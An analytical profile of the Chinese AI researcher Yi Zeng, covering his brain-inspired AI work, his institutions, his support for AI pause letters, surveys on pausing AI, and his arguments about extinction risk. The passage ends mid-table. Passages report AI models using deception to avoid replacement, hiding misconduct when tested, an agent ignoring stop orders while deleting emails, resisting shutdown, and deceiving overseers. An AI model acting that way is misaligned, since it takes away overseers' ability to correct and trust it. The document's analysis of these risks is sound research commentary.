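# Yi Zeng on pausing AI development and governing its catastrophic risks

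## Who Yi Zeng is and the institutions he leads

Yi Zeng (曾毅) is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national research institution in Beijing. He builds computer models of the brain and works on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. Readers outside China are most likely to know him as a signatory of two documents from 2023: an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety's short statement on the risk of human extinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements on AI risk by the Californian research group MIRI, lists both signatures. TechNode (2023) counted only three Chinese experts among the more than 370 people who had signed the extinction statement by then.

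Chinese sources put the surname first and write Zeng Yi. Another AI safety researcher named Yi Zeng works on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training.

Zeng, who warns about human extinction from AI, works inside China's public research system. A Beijing city science and technology program funded his main recent paper on AI safety. Academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, and a small group of Chinese scientists was already raising AI safety concerns in the late 2010s. Zeng's institutional roles help get his opinions heard but don't make them government policy.

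Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value, and superalignment means doing this for a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

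Zeng has sometimes defined AGI more strictly. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) define it as AI that can complete all the tasks humans can and adapt to its surroundings by itself. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence, and they use "strong AI" to cover both. Under their definition of AGI, a model can beat people on a great many tests and still not qualify.

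### Building AI from the neuron up

Zeng, born in 1982, joined the Institute of Automation in 2012 and rose there to full researcher, according to *曾毅*, his entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. In a statement included in the entry, he writes that he studies the brain because no other system combines perception, reasoning, language and movement so closely, learns on its own, perhaps even has self-awareness, and keeps running for decades. He therefore sees the brain as an important route to human-level AI and eventually beyond it. Zeng, who signed the pause letter, has described surpassing human intelligence as the ultimate goal of his field, adding that researchers must attend to its risks and ethics along the way.

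His group's main tool is a software platform, which Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *BrainCog*, describe in detail. It uses spiking neural networks. In the networks behind today's chatbots, an artificial neuron takes in numbers, weighs and adds them, and passes on another number. A spiking neuron behaves more like a living cell. It holds a voltage $V$ that rises as input arrives and leaks away when none does. In one common version the rule is

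$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -V + I$$

where $I$ is the incoming current and $\tau$ sets how slowly the voltage changes. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse (the spike) and the voltage resets. The network's signals lie in how many spikes its neurons fire, and when.

Several of the learning rules come from biology as well. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. The effect fades exponentially as the time between the two spikes grows. But BrainCog runs on PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, and can also train its networks with a version of backpropagation, the method mainstream AI uses.

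The group assembles these parts into circuits that correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain, covering perception, decisions, movement, reasoning and social cognition. Some of the results are modest engineering, such as a model that learns the game Flappy Bird in a human-like way and another that composes music in different styles. Others are closer to neuroscience. In one simulation of working memory, the researchers replaced rodent neurons with human ones without changing the wiring, and the network remembered images markedly better. They infer that evolution improved individual neurons as well as the structure of the brain.

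The social experiments bear most directly on his view of today's AI. Robots running BrainCog models passed a multi-robot version of the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognizes itself in a mirror. They also passed a safety experiment adapted from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Zeng and colleagues claim only that the robots have a "preliminary ability" to perceive and understand self and others. That seems right, because a robot can recognize its own reflection without having anything like a person's sense of self.

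Zeng thinks a machine needs a sense of self before it can understand anything. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw on Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty philosopher who taught about the origins of good and evil, to reach this conclusion. They say an AI system has neither good nor evil in it until training on human data puts both in. Developers then use human feedback to teach the system to tell them apart. But this knowledge comes from understanding, understanding comes from thinking, and thinking requires a self, a point they take from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". They conclude that current systems, which have no self, process information without understanding it, and that training by human feedback is a "very misleading" way to seek a moral machine.

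The argument depends on a link between thinking and a self, which the paper does little to support. Descartes inferred from thinking that a thinker exists, but he did not show that a machine must have a built-in sense of self before it can think. Anyone who judges understanding by what a system can do will see no reason to accept the premise. The paper also cites evidence that language models can grasp and induce false beliefs in other agents, which is in tension with the claim that they have no real understanding. Zeng could answer that deception is information processing too. That would save the claim but make it very hard to test, since no exam result could count against it.

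He has kept to this view in public. In February 2025 he said that AI was advancing quickly on data and computing power but remained far from "true scientific AI" and from AGI, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025). By scientific AI he means the original project of reproducing intelligence in a computational model, as opposed to the information-processing tools that people now call AI. He drew the same distinction that November in an interview in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*. He also traced his interest to the film *Artificial Intelligence*, in which scientists model the human brain to build a machine with emotions. He advised students to "act small", for instance by simulating a single neuron as the first step towards an emotional AI.

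Zeng is still concerned about current systems because he considers a system that acts without understanding a hazard in itself. In one slide of *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he asks what to do about machine intelligence that only seems intelligent and "may be Very Risky".

### The Beijing AI Principles and the 2021 survey

The record shows that Zeng's worry about AI predates ChatGPT and the letters of 2023, though the early evidence is milder than what came later.

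On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), with Zeng as lead drafter. The principles were backed by Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Zeng also once directed BAAI's research center on AI ethics and safety, according to an older biography at GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation.

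The document has fifteen principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Most cover topics common to AI ethics codes of the period, such as privacy, fairness, consent and employment. But the last, "Long-term Planning", explicitly names AGI and superintelligence. It encourages continuous research on their potential risks and calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future. Another principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

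So Zeng had listed superintelligence as a risk almost four years before the pause letter. The clause only calls for study, and does not mention extinction or limit what anyone may build. It also cannot be read purely as Zeng's own opinion, because the text had to suit all of its many institutional backers. But their support shows that by 2019 leading Chinese universities and an alliance of technology firms would endorse a warning about superintelligence, at least in this mild form. TechNode (2019) noticed the clause and judged that the Principles had more substance than the "bland" set just published by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, but complained that the Principles still lacked concrete steps for implementation.

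Two years later, between May and July 2021, Zeng's team ran an online questionnaire about strong AI and its existential risk, and collected 1,032 valid answers. Only about 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, and most of the rest worked in other professions. About 77% of respondents thought that strong AI should be developed, and about 68% thought that it would pose an existential risk to humanity, so many must have held both views. Among 63 participants with honors from Chinese AI and computing societies or from BAAI, the figures were slightly higher, at 79% and 72%.

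The team distributed the questionnaire through WeChat, personal contacts and invitations, so the percentages describe the people it reached, not Chinese scientists in general. The survey is firmer evidence about Zeng, because it shows that he was asking about extinction-level risk well before the subject became popular. Zeng and Sun published the results in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. They concluded that society must not ignore the existential risks, but also that preventing the development of strong AI would go against what most respondents wanted. The second point is somewhat surprising, since Zeng was about to sign the letter.

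### The four institutions

Zeng leads four bodies that deal with AI risk. Three belong to the state or answer to it, and the status of the fourth is unclear.

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is part of the Institute of Automation, and so of the state's research system. Its stated purpose is to connect work on AI risk and ethics across cultures. According to its website, its plans include comparing the ethical principles that different countries have issued, building platforms that help developers avoid risks, and making technical models of ethical AI. Zeng and the philosopher Huw Price launched a sister project on 4 November 2019, according to the same site. It is a joint China-UK center with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Zeng had therefore been working regularly with British researchers on the impacts of AI for more than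 three years before he signed the Western letters.

Zeng is the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, but its institutional status is less clear. The acknowledgments of the strong AI survey credit staff from the center and the International Research Center, which suggests that both existed by mid-2021, unless the 2023 report used newer affiliations. His slides on living in harmony with AGI give an email address at the center, so it seems to host his more speculative work. His biographies at Responsible AI UK, a British research program, and at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, mention the center but don't state its legal form or who supervises it.

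*Super Co-alignment* lists "Long-term AI, China" as an affiliation separate from the Academy. This suggests that the center is not a unit of the Academy, but it does not show that the center is independent in practice. Seven of the paper's sixteen authors give that affiliation. All seven also belong to the Beijing institute that Zeng heads, and six also belong to his laboratory at the Academy, so the center shares people with state bodies.

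That Beijing institute is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Several city government bureaus set it up on 3 September 2024, with Zeng in charge. His deputy, Wei Kai, directs an AI institute at a think tank under the national industry ministry, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises Beijing-AISI, according to a profile by the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University. The profile calls it a "new-type research and development institution". That label alone doesn't settle its legal form, but its founders and supervisor make it a municipal body in practice. Its job is to build safety and governance frameworks for AI, link research with industry self-regulation and government oversight, and study long-term risks. Its partners include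 Peking University, Tsinghua University and several companies.

Beijing-AISI is a local body, though its name resembles those of the national AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), China had no national institute in 2024, only similar local bodies in Beijing and Shanghai. A national network, CnAISDA, followed in 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that its member list included the Institute of Automation but not Beijing-AISI, though the July 2026 edition of the MIRI report lists Zeng among the network's leaders.

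The newest of the four is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. It made its first official appearance in March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The Institute of Automation leads it, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University are co-founders. Zeng is founding director, and Liu Chao, a professor of psychology, is deputy director. The Liu Chao Lab says the Beijing laboratory has more than 50 researchers in fields including AI, brain science and ethics.

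The laboratory, which is backed by the city of Beijing, is meant to find ways to oversee and control advanced models and, eventually, superintelligence. Its plan reflects Zeng's theory that morality needs a self. It combines outside supervision with "internal mechanism alignment", which means giving the machine something like self-awareness and empathy so that it behaves well of its own accord.

Zeng also holds several advisory posts, none of which makes him a regulator. In China, he is a board member of the national governance committee for next-generation AI, under the Ministry of Science and Technology, and of the AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee. He co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Abroad, he has served on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics and the World Health Organization's group on AI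 in health, and he is a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR. In October 2023, he joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

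## His support for a pause in AI training

Zeng's best-known act in favor of a pause was signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model and barely a week old. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

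During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols was supposed to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general. Companies could keep selling their existing models, as the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

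One problem is how to tell in advance whether a model will be "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute proposed measuring the computation used in a training run, which roughly tracks how capable the model turns out, and stopping runs above a limit that it did not specify.

The institute's PDF of the letter, from May 2023, lists Zeng among the most prominent signatories. It gives his post at the Institute of Automation and his role as lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, which distinguish him from the jailbreak researcher of the same name. The letter leaked early and some people added false names to it, but the institute later vouched for the names at the top of the list.

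Zeng's signature shows little about which parts of the letter he agreed with. The institute's staff wrote the text with advice from AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign. One Chinese signatory, surnamed Zhang, supported the letter's security concerns but not everything in it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

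### The extinction statement and his defense of both texts

Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The sentence names a priority but does not call for a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, and none of them is among the prominent signatories of the pause letter. They could agree that AI might kill everyone while continuing to train AI systems. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety describes its statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risk, and the letter as a call for a specific policy with a clear time frame.

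Zeng defended both documents in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, an essay that his International Research Center posted and the state-run Global Times printed on 4 June 2023. He wrote that they were "not aimed at impeding the development of AI" but at finding a path to its "steady and healthy development". Although odd for a letter whose main demand was a halt, this description can be reconciled with the text because the halt was temporary and applied only to the largest training runs.

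But his own list of next steps does not include a pause. He wanted developers to build and release safety solutions, and everyone from users to governments to learn about the risks. He wanted researchers to stress-test the ways AI might threaten human survival, and countries to set up a global safety committee. Labs could train the next model while all of this went ahead. He also considered near-term AI, which acts without understanding, a more pressing danger than superintelligence, and a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left existing systems in use.

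So the essay is better evidence that he wanted more safety work than that he wanted a halt for its own sake. He may well have seen the pause as a way to get that work done. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, but he also did not argue for its six-month length or for GPT-4 as the cut-off.

### What people in China told his team

Zeng and three colleagues also surveyed people in China about the letter. By 4 April 2023 they had received 566 anonymous responses to an online questionnaire, and they published the results in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). Of the respondents, 27.39% supported the pause on systems above GPT-4, and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models for six months. Another 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% thought one would have no effect. The team does not account for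 the remaining 6.88%.

The two groups in favor of a pause together outnumber the opponents, 33.04% to 30.57%. The difference is about 14 people, which would not be statistically significant even in a random sample.

Supporters worried that nobody could explain or control the models, that people would misuse them, and that regulation was too far behind. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the harms, or that governance could keep up without a halt. Others called the proposal "just a show". A few thought large models were overrated and didn't deserve so much national investment, which is close to Zeng's own view of them.

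A much larger share, 90.81%, wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Even among opponents of the pause, 82.66% did. The team concluded that these people see such frameworks as the key to the problem. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a question that didn't specify what the framework would contain. People can easily agree to safety rules without knowing what the rules forbid, and a rule about models in use may not limit the training of new ones.

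The survey has serious limits. The team does not explain how it sampled respondents, so it is unclear whom they represent. They were not typical of the public in early 2023, since 92.05% already knew about giant AI models. The write-up is also careless in places. For example, it attributes one opinion to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person.

A more important slip concerns the people who work on large models. One passage gives 45.71% as the share of the pause's opponents who were such practitioners, while another gives it as the share of such practitioners who opposed the pause. The second is probably correct, which would mean that a little under half of the practitioners in the sample opposed a pause. The overall percentages imply 173 opponents, and no whole number of people out of 173 comes to 45.71%. A group of 70 practitioners would fit both this figure (32 of 70) and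 the 81.43% of practitioners who wanted mandatory frameworks (57 of 70).

Americans were much keener on the idea. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked students at Tsinghua and Peking universities a similar question and collected the American results for comparison.

| Poll | What it asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's team, China, April 2023 | Pausing training above GPT-4, or all large-model research, for six months | 33.04% | 30.57% |
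| Corvino and Li, 1,028 elite students, April 2024 | Pausing large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| YouGov, United States, 2023 | Pausing certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, United States, 2023 | The same proposal, with the letter mentioned | 51% | 25% |

Zeng's team let people answer that a pause would not work, and nearly a third did. The students could only agree, disagree or stay neutral, so a student who liked the idea but thought it would not work had to pick one of those. Among people who took a side, support was about 52% in Zeng's survey, 45% among the students, 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll and roughly three quarters in YouGov's. The gap between the countries is smaller on this measure but remains.

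I would not read a national attitude into this, given one sample of unknown origin and another from two elite universities.

Corvino and Li report that 85.3% of the students also wanted the government to regulate AI, so in both Chinese surveys people were far more willing to accept rules than a halt.

### Whether a pause could hold

The respondents who expected no effect were right about 2023. The leading labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. In his June essay, Zeng described the AI race as "in full swing" and work on preventing the risks as "stretched thin".

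The Future of Life Institute had anticipated that the labs might privately welcome a pause but feel they had to keep going because their competitors would. It thought this pressure would ease if all of them committed at once. The letter's conditions about verification and "all key actors" matter because a lab that stops alone gives up its lead without making anyone safer. But the institute had no way to inspect or punish anyone, and its fallback was intervention by governments, which had shown little sign of acting.

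Zeng replied in 2023 that someone has to go first. Perhaps only a minority had signed, he wrote, but when a minority steps forward to raise awareness, the majority will eventually help to change things. That is a decent reason to sign a letter the labs will probably ignore, but it doesn't make a pause enforceable.

The other common objection is that a pause helps rivals. The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control. But it also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to finish them would give rivals more time too, which weakens the first reply.

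The pause would at first have had little effect on developers in China, Zeng's own country, because few labs could train anything more powerful than GPT-4 in March 2023 and the leading ones were American. Nothing suggests that this was his motive for supporting it, and the letter's terms would also have covered any Chinese lab that reached the threshold.

He discussed rivalry between countries in an interview that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published on 9 January 2026. The interviewer said that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed, and asked how to stop blind competition from ending in a loss of control. Zeng answered that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for all of humanity would require cooperation. This explains why every country would gain from an agreement, but it doesn't address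 the hard part of the objection, which is what a government should do if others refuse to join.

### From a pause to slowing down

By then the Future of Life Institute had released a stronger proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, which set a minimum length for the pause and a threshold based on an existing model, the prohibition has no end date and applies only to a kind of system that did not yet exist.

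It is unclear whether Zeng signed the appeal to ban the development of superintelligence. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as Chinese signatories, and the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, mentions Yao but not Zeng. MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, credits Zeng with the two 2023 documents but does not mention this appeal. An anonymous blog post, *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), quotes him supporting the appeal but does not list him as a signatory.

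He does accept the statement's main premise. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. On that view, the first condition for lifting the prohibition has not been met. But someone can believe this without wanting a ban, and his own recommendations have been milder. Two weeks after the statement came out, he gave a lecture in Beijing. According to Yenching Academy's account, he asked for AI to stay within set boundaries and for a "measured approach" in high-risk uses. The account records no call for a pause.

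The People's Daily interview is the clearest guide to his recent position. English readers mostly know it from the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (12 February 2026). The interviewer first asked why so many prominent people had signed the October statement. Zeng explained their fears but did not say whether he had signed it himself. He ended by saying it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to chase quick success.

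This is weaker than the letter he signed in 2023. He gave no length of time or threshold, and he did not say who should slow down first. He went further in another passage, saying that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence while there are no rules for it. Read strictly, that means holding back until the rules exist, which is close to the October statement, but it could also be read loosely to allow any development that a government calls careful.

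In the full Chinese text, the greater duty falls especially on "developed countries" that hold advanced technology. China classes itself as a developing country, so Chinese readers would take the remark as aimed mainly at the United States. The English excerpts omit the word "developed" and the interviewer's question about rivalry, so the duty seems to apply equally to China.

Even the mild version goes further than the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, did ten months later. In November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that AI could come to threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*.

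Some of the companies that ignored the 2023 letter have since moved towards its position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace of frontier development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed, according to DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The 2023 letter asked every key actor to pause for at least six months, with outside verification, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. Anthropic's voluntary delay covered only one company and was about a quarter as long.

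## His argument that AI could cause human extinction

Zeng makes two arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, one about today's systems and one about superintelligence. He made both in a June 2023 essay for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and again that July in a briefing to the UN Security Council. He told the Council that "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind will be present" in both the short and the long term. The center published the text of the briefing as *AI for the good of international peace and security*.

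Written out as premises, the short-term argument is roughly this:

1. Current AI processes information without understanding what people are or what life and death mean.
2. It can therefore make mistakes nobody would predict, and cannot realize that an action threatens human survival.
3. It can exploit human weaknesses such as hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding.
4. People may not notice the danger in time.
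5. So AI could cause human extinction before anyone builds AGI.

The long-term argument is shorter:

1. Superintelligence may be so far above human intelligence that it regards people as people regard ants.
2. It may compete with people for resources.
3. Nobody has given it a practical reason to protect humanity, and doing so may take decades.
4. So superintelligence could cause human extinction.

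In the essay, Zeng attributes the claim about resources to "many" people and does not quite assert it himself. MIRI quotes a firmer version, dated March 2024, in which superintelligence "will" see humans as ants. The rest of the wording is so close to the essay's that this is probably another translation of the same text, so I would not treat it as evidence that his view hardened.

His definition of superintelligence has changed more. In the interview that China Daily excerpted in February 2026, he called it a "life-like entity" that surpasses people in every respect and would develop its own consciousness. In their 2025 paper on super co-alignment, Zeng and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires only that an intellect greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain. Bostrom's definition suits the argument better because it includes a machine that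 could outthink humanity without being conscious. Zeng's own definition excludes such a machine, though it could be just as dangerous.

### Whether understanding matters

Zeng explained his first premise to the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao in May 2023. A language model has no "I", he said, so it cannot tell itself from others, take another person's perspective or feel empathy. If a user says they are unhappy and the chatbot asks how to cheer them up, it has only linked one piece of text to another. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering similarly says that models mainly compute the most probable output and lack genuine perception.

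These systems can now do far more than they could in 2023. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zeng could accept all this and keep his premise, because he does not think performance proves understanding. In his slides on living with AGI, he quotes the view, associated with Alan Turing, that a machine that behaves as intelligently as a person is as intelligent as a person, and asks whether we should question it.

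This defense weakens Zeng's second premise, which depends on inferring a machine's mistakes from its lack of understanding. If a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding anything, we can infer very little from its lack of understanding about which mistakes it will make.

His argument would be stronger if he dropped the word "understanding" and said that current AI, however capable, does not reliably act on what people care about. Researchers can test that claim, and the proof is not evidence against it. Nobody has software that catches actions that might hurt people the way mathematicians' software catches a false step.

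It is also unclear whether a lack of understanding makes AI more dangerous overall, since more understanding should reduce accidents but increase the capacity for deliberate harm. A system that doesn't understand death might kill people by following a badly worded order. But a system that understands people well is better at deceiving them, and understanding death doesn't stop people from committing murder. Zeng and colleagues partly concede this point, warning that an AI with a strong theory of mind could use deception and manipulation to escape oversight.

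The premise about human weaknesses seems to conflict with the first, since exploiting someone's prejudices appears to require some understanding of them. Zeng in effect answered this at the April 2026 panel with Senator Sanders. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he called AI a "mirror" that picks up bad behavior from human data. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human society for every one. This is a fair answer because a model can repeat a con artist's lines without understanding what a con is. But threats that people have met before do little to support his claim that AI fails in unpredictable ways.

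Zeng told the panel that people lose control if they hand decisions to AI, or if they cannot perceive when and how to step in. He added that AI may process information too fast for anyone to spot the risk. According to the machine transcript in FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI agent to tidy an inbox. The agent began deleting all the emails. The researcher noticed and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going.

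The biggest gap in Zeng's argument is the step from serious harm to extinction. AI that inflames hatred could damage trust between people or help start a war, but killing everyone would take much more. The most concrete route he gives is through weapons. He listed lethal autonomous weapons among the dangers in 2023 and told the Security Council that humans must always make the final decision on nuclear weapons. The danger from weapons depends heavily on what people let AI control. His short-term argument is a decent case that current AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but a much weaker case that it could cause extinction.

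### The military story

In November 2025, an audience member at Peking University asked Zeng about the imminent threat from AI. He first described a hypothetical system that is ordered to finish a computation at any cost and eliminates humans to monopolize computing resources. According to Yenching Academy's account, he then said he knew of "a true case" in which a military AI, instructed to eliminate targets at all costs, classified an officer who tried to stop it as an obstruction and tried to attack him.

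This closely resembles a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. In PolitiFact's summary of his account, an AI drone in a simulation had to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. Its training had rewarded destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who told it not to. After further training taught it to spare the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

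None of this happened, even in simulation. The society published a correction on 2 June 2023, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it. Full Fact quotes the correction in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*.

Zeng was probably referring to this story, but he gave no country, date or source and did not mention a drone or a tower. If he was referring to it, he presented a thought experiment as fact more than two years after the correction, and his answer contains no real case.

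The journalists Stratton and Kehrt point out that Hamilton's denial did not rule out such behavior. But the story fits Zeng's first premise badly, because the imagined drone attacks its operator after working out that the operator is in its way. Its problem is a bad goal, not a failure to understand what the operator does.

Zeng cited better evidence in the full People's Daily interview of January 2026. He pointed to research in which leading language models used deception to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they realized they were being tested. These findings are about real models, although in test settings.

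### What the ants show

The ant analogy, as Zeng used it in 2023, suggests indifference more than hostility. People who build a road over a nest generally do so because they want the road, without hating the ants or giving them any thought.

Indifference alone does not lead to extinction, since ants have survived human indifference. The long-term argument therefore depends on superintelligence having a goal that conflicts with human survival. Competition for resources would create such a conflict, so Zeng's conclusion depends on the claim he attributed to "many" people. He gave another possible route in the People's Daily interview, where he said that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic once great capability amplifies it. At the Sanders panel, Max Tegmark of MIT cited an older prediction by the researcher Steve Omohundro that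 a smart enough AI with almost any goal will resist shutdown because it can't achieve the goal if it is off.

The comparison also leaves out that ants did not make us. Zeng and colleagues raise this point about Bostrom's similar comparison with gorillas, who have no effective way to shape human behavior. People do have a chance to shape a superintelligence before it exists.

Zeng has since applied the analogy to how humans treat other species. In his November 2025 lecture he said that chatbots asked about the relationship between ants and people typically list uses for ants, such as in medicine, jam or animal feed. He asked whether people who fear superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants. When Sanders asked him about the ants in April 2026, he said that AI learns from human conduct, so treating other species more kindly would help teach it to be "super altruistic".

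Zeng offers little evidence for this claim about how AI learns. Human writing is full of kindness as well as cruelty, and developers can choose which to reward. A superintelligence might also find our treatment of ants irrelevant to how it should treat us.

### An AI that cares of its own accord

Zeng's remedy starts from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. He expects this method to fail for superintelligence because the ratings stop being useful once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

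Other researchers have tried using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to superintelligence, because the stronger system could deceive its supervisor undetected and might see no reason to keep learning from it.

Their paper on super co-alignment proposes that people keep the final decision, with automated tools to find and explain where an AI's values go wrong. It also proposes that the AI have a morality of its own, and that humans and AI revise their shared values together over time.

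The inner morality is meant to develop in stages, following a theory that morality in mammals began as care for offspring and then extended to kin and larger groups. A machine would first learn to perceive its own body, remember its experiences and recognize the effects of its actions. It would then learn to infer what others think and to share their feelings. Moral intuition and altruism are supposed to develop from these abilities.

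Evidence on the link between a sense of self and reading other minds is mixed. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that suppressing models' claims to be conscious at first hurt every model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks, but that this changed with each new release. A model's statements about itself are also poor evidence of whether it has a self.

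### The vat experiment

The super co-alignment paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. It cites a study from Zeng's group, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a simple form of artificial empathy. The scenario comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

Their agent moves around a small grid. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 points for every step. It can smash the vats next to it, but if it walks into one, it stays trapped until the episode ends. In some layouts, another figure is already trapped. The environment itself neither rewards a rescue nor penalizes breaking a vat.

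The researchers then add two rewards of their own. The agent keeps $N$ imaginary scoring systems, each of which assigns random rewards to actions in different situations. From its own experience it learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the score it could expect under system $i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Being trapped usually means a low score, since the agent can't go anywhere. The empathy reward applies the same estimates to the other figure's situation:

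$$E(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl(Q_i(o,a)-Q_i(o,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Here $o$ is the other figure's situation and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The reward is positive when an action, such as smashing the other figure's vat, leaves that figure better off than inaction would. A separate penalty applies when an action lowers the agent's own imagined scores, to discourage needless damage. The researchers choose the weight of each term.

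These are the rescue rates in the four layouts with a trapped figure:

| Layout | Goal only | Goal and damage penalty | Goal and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
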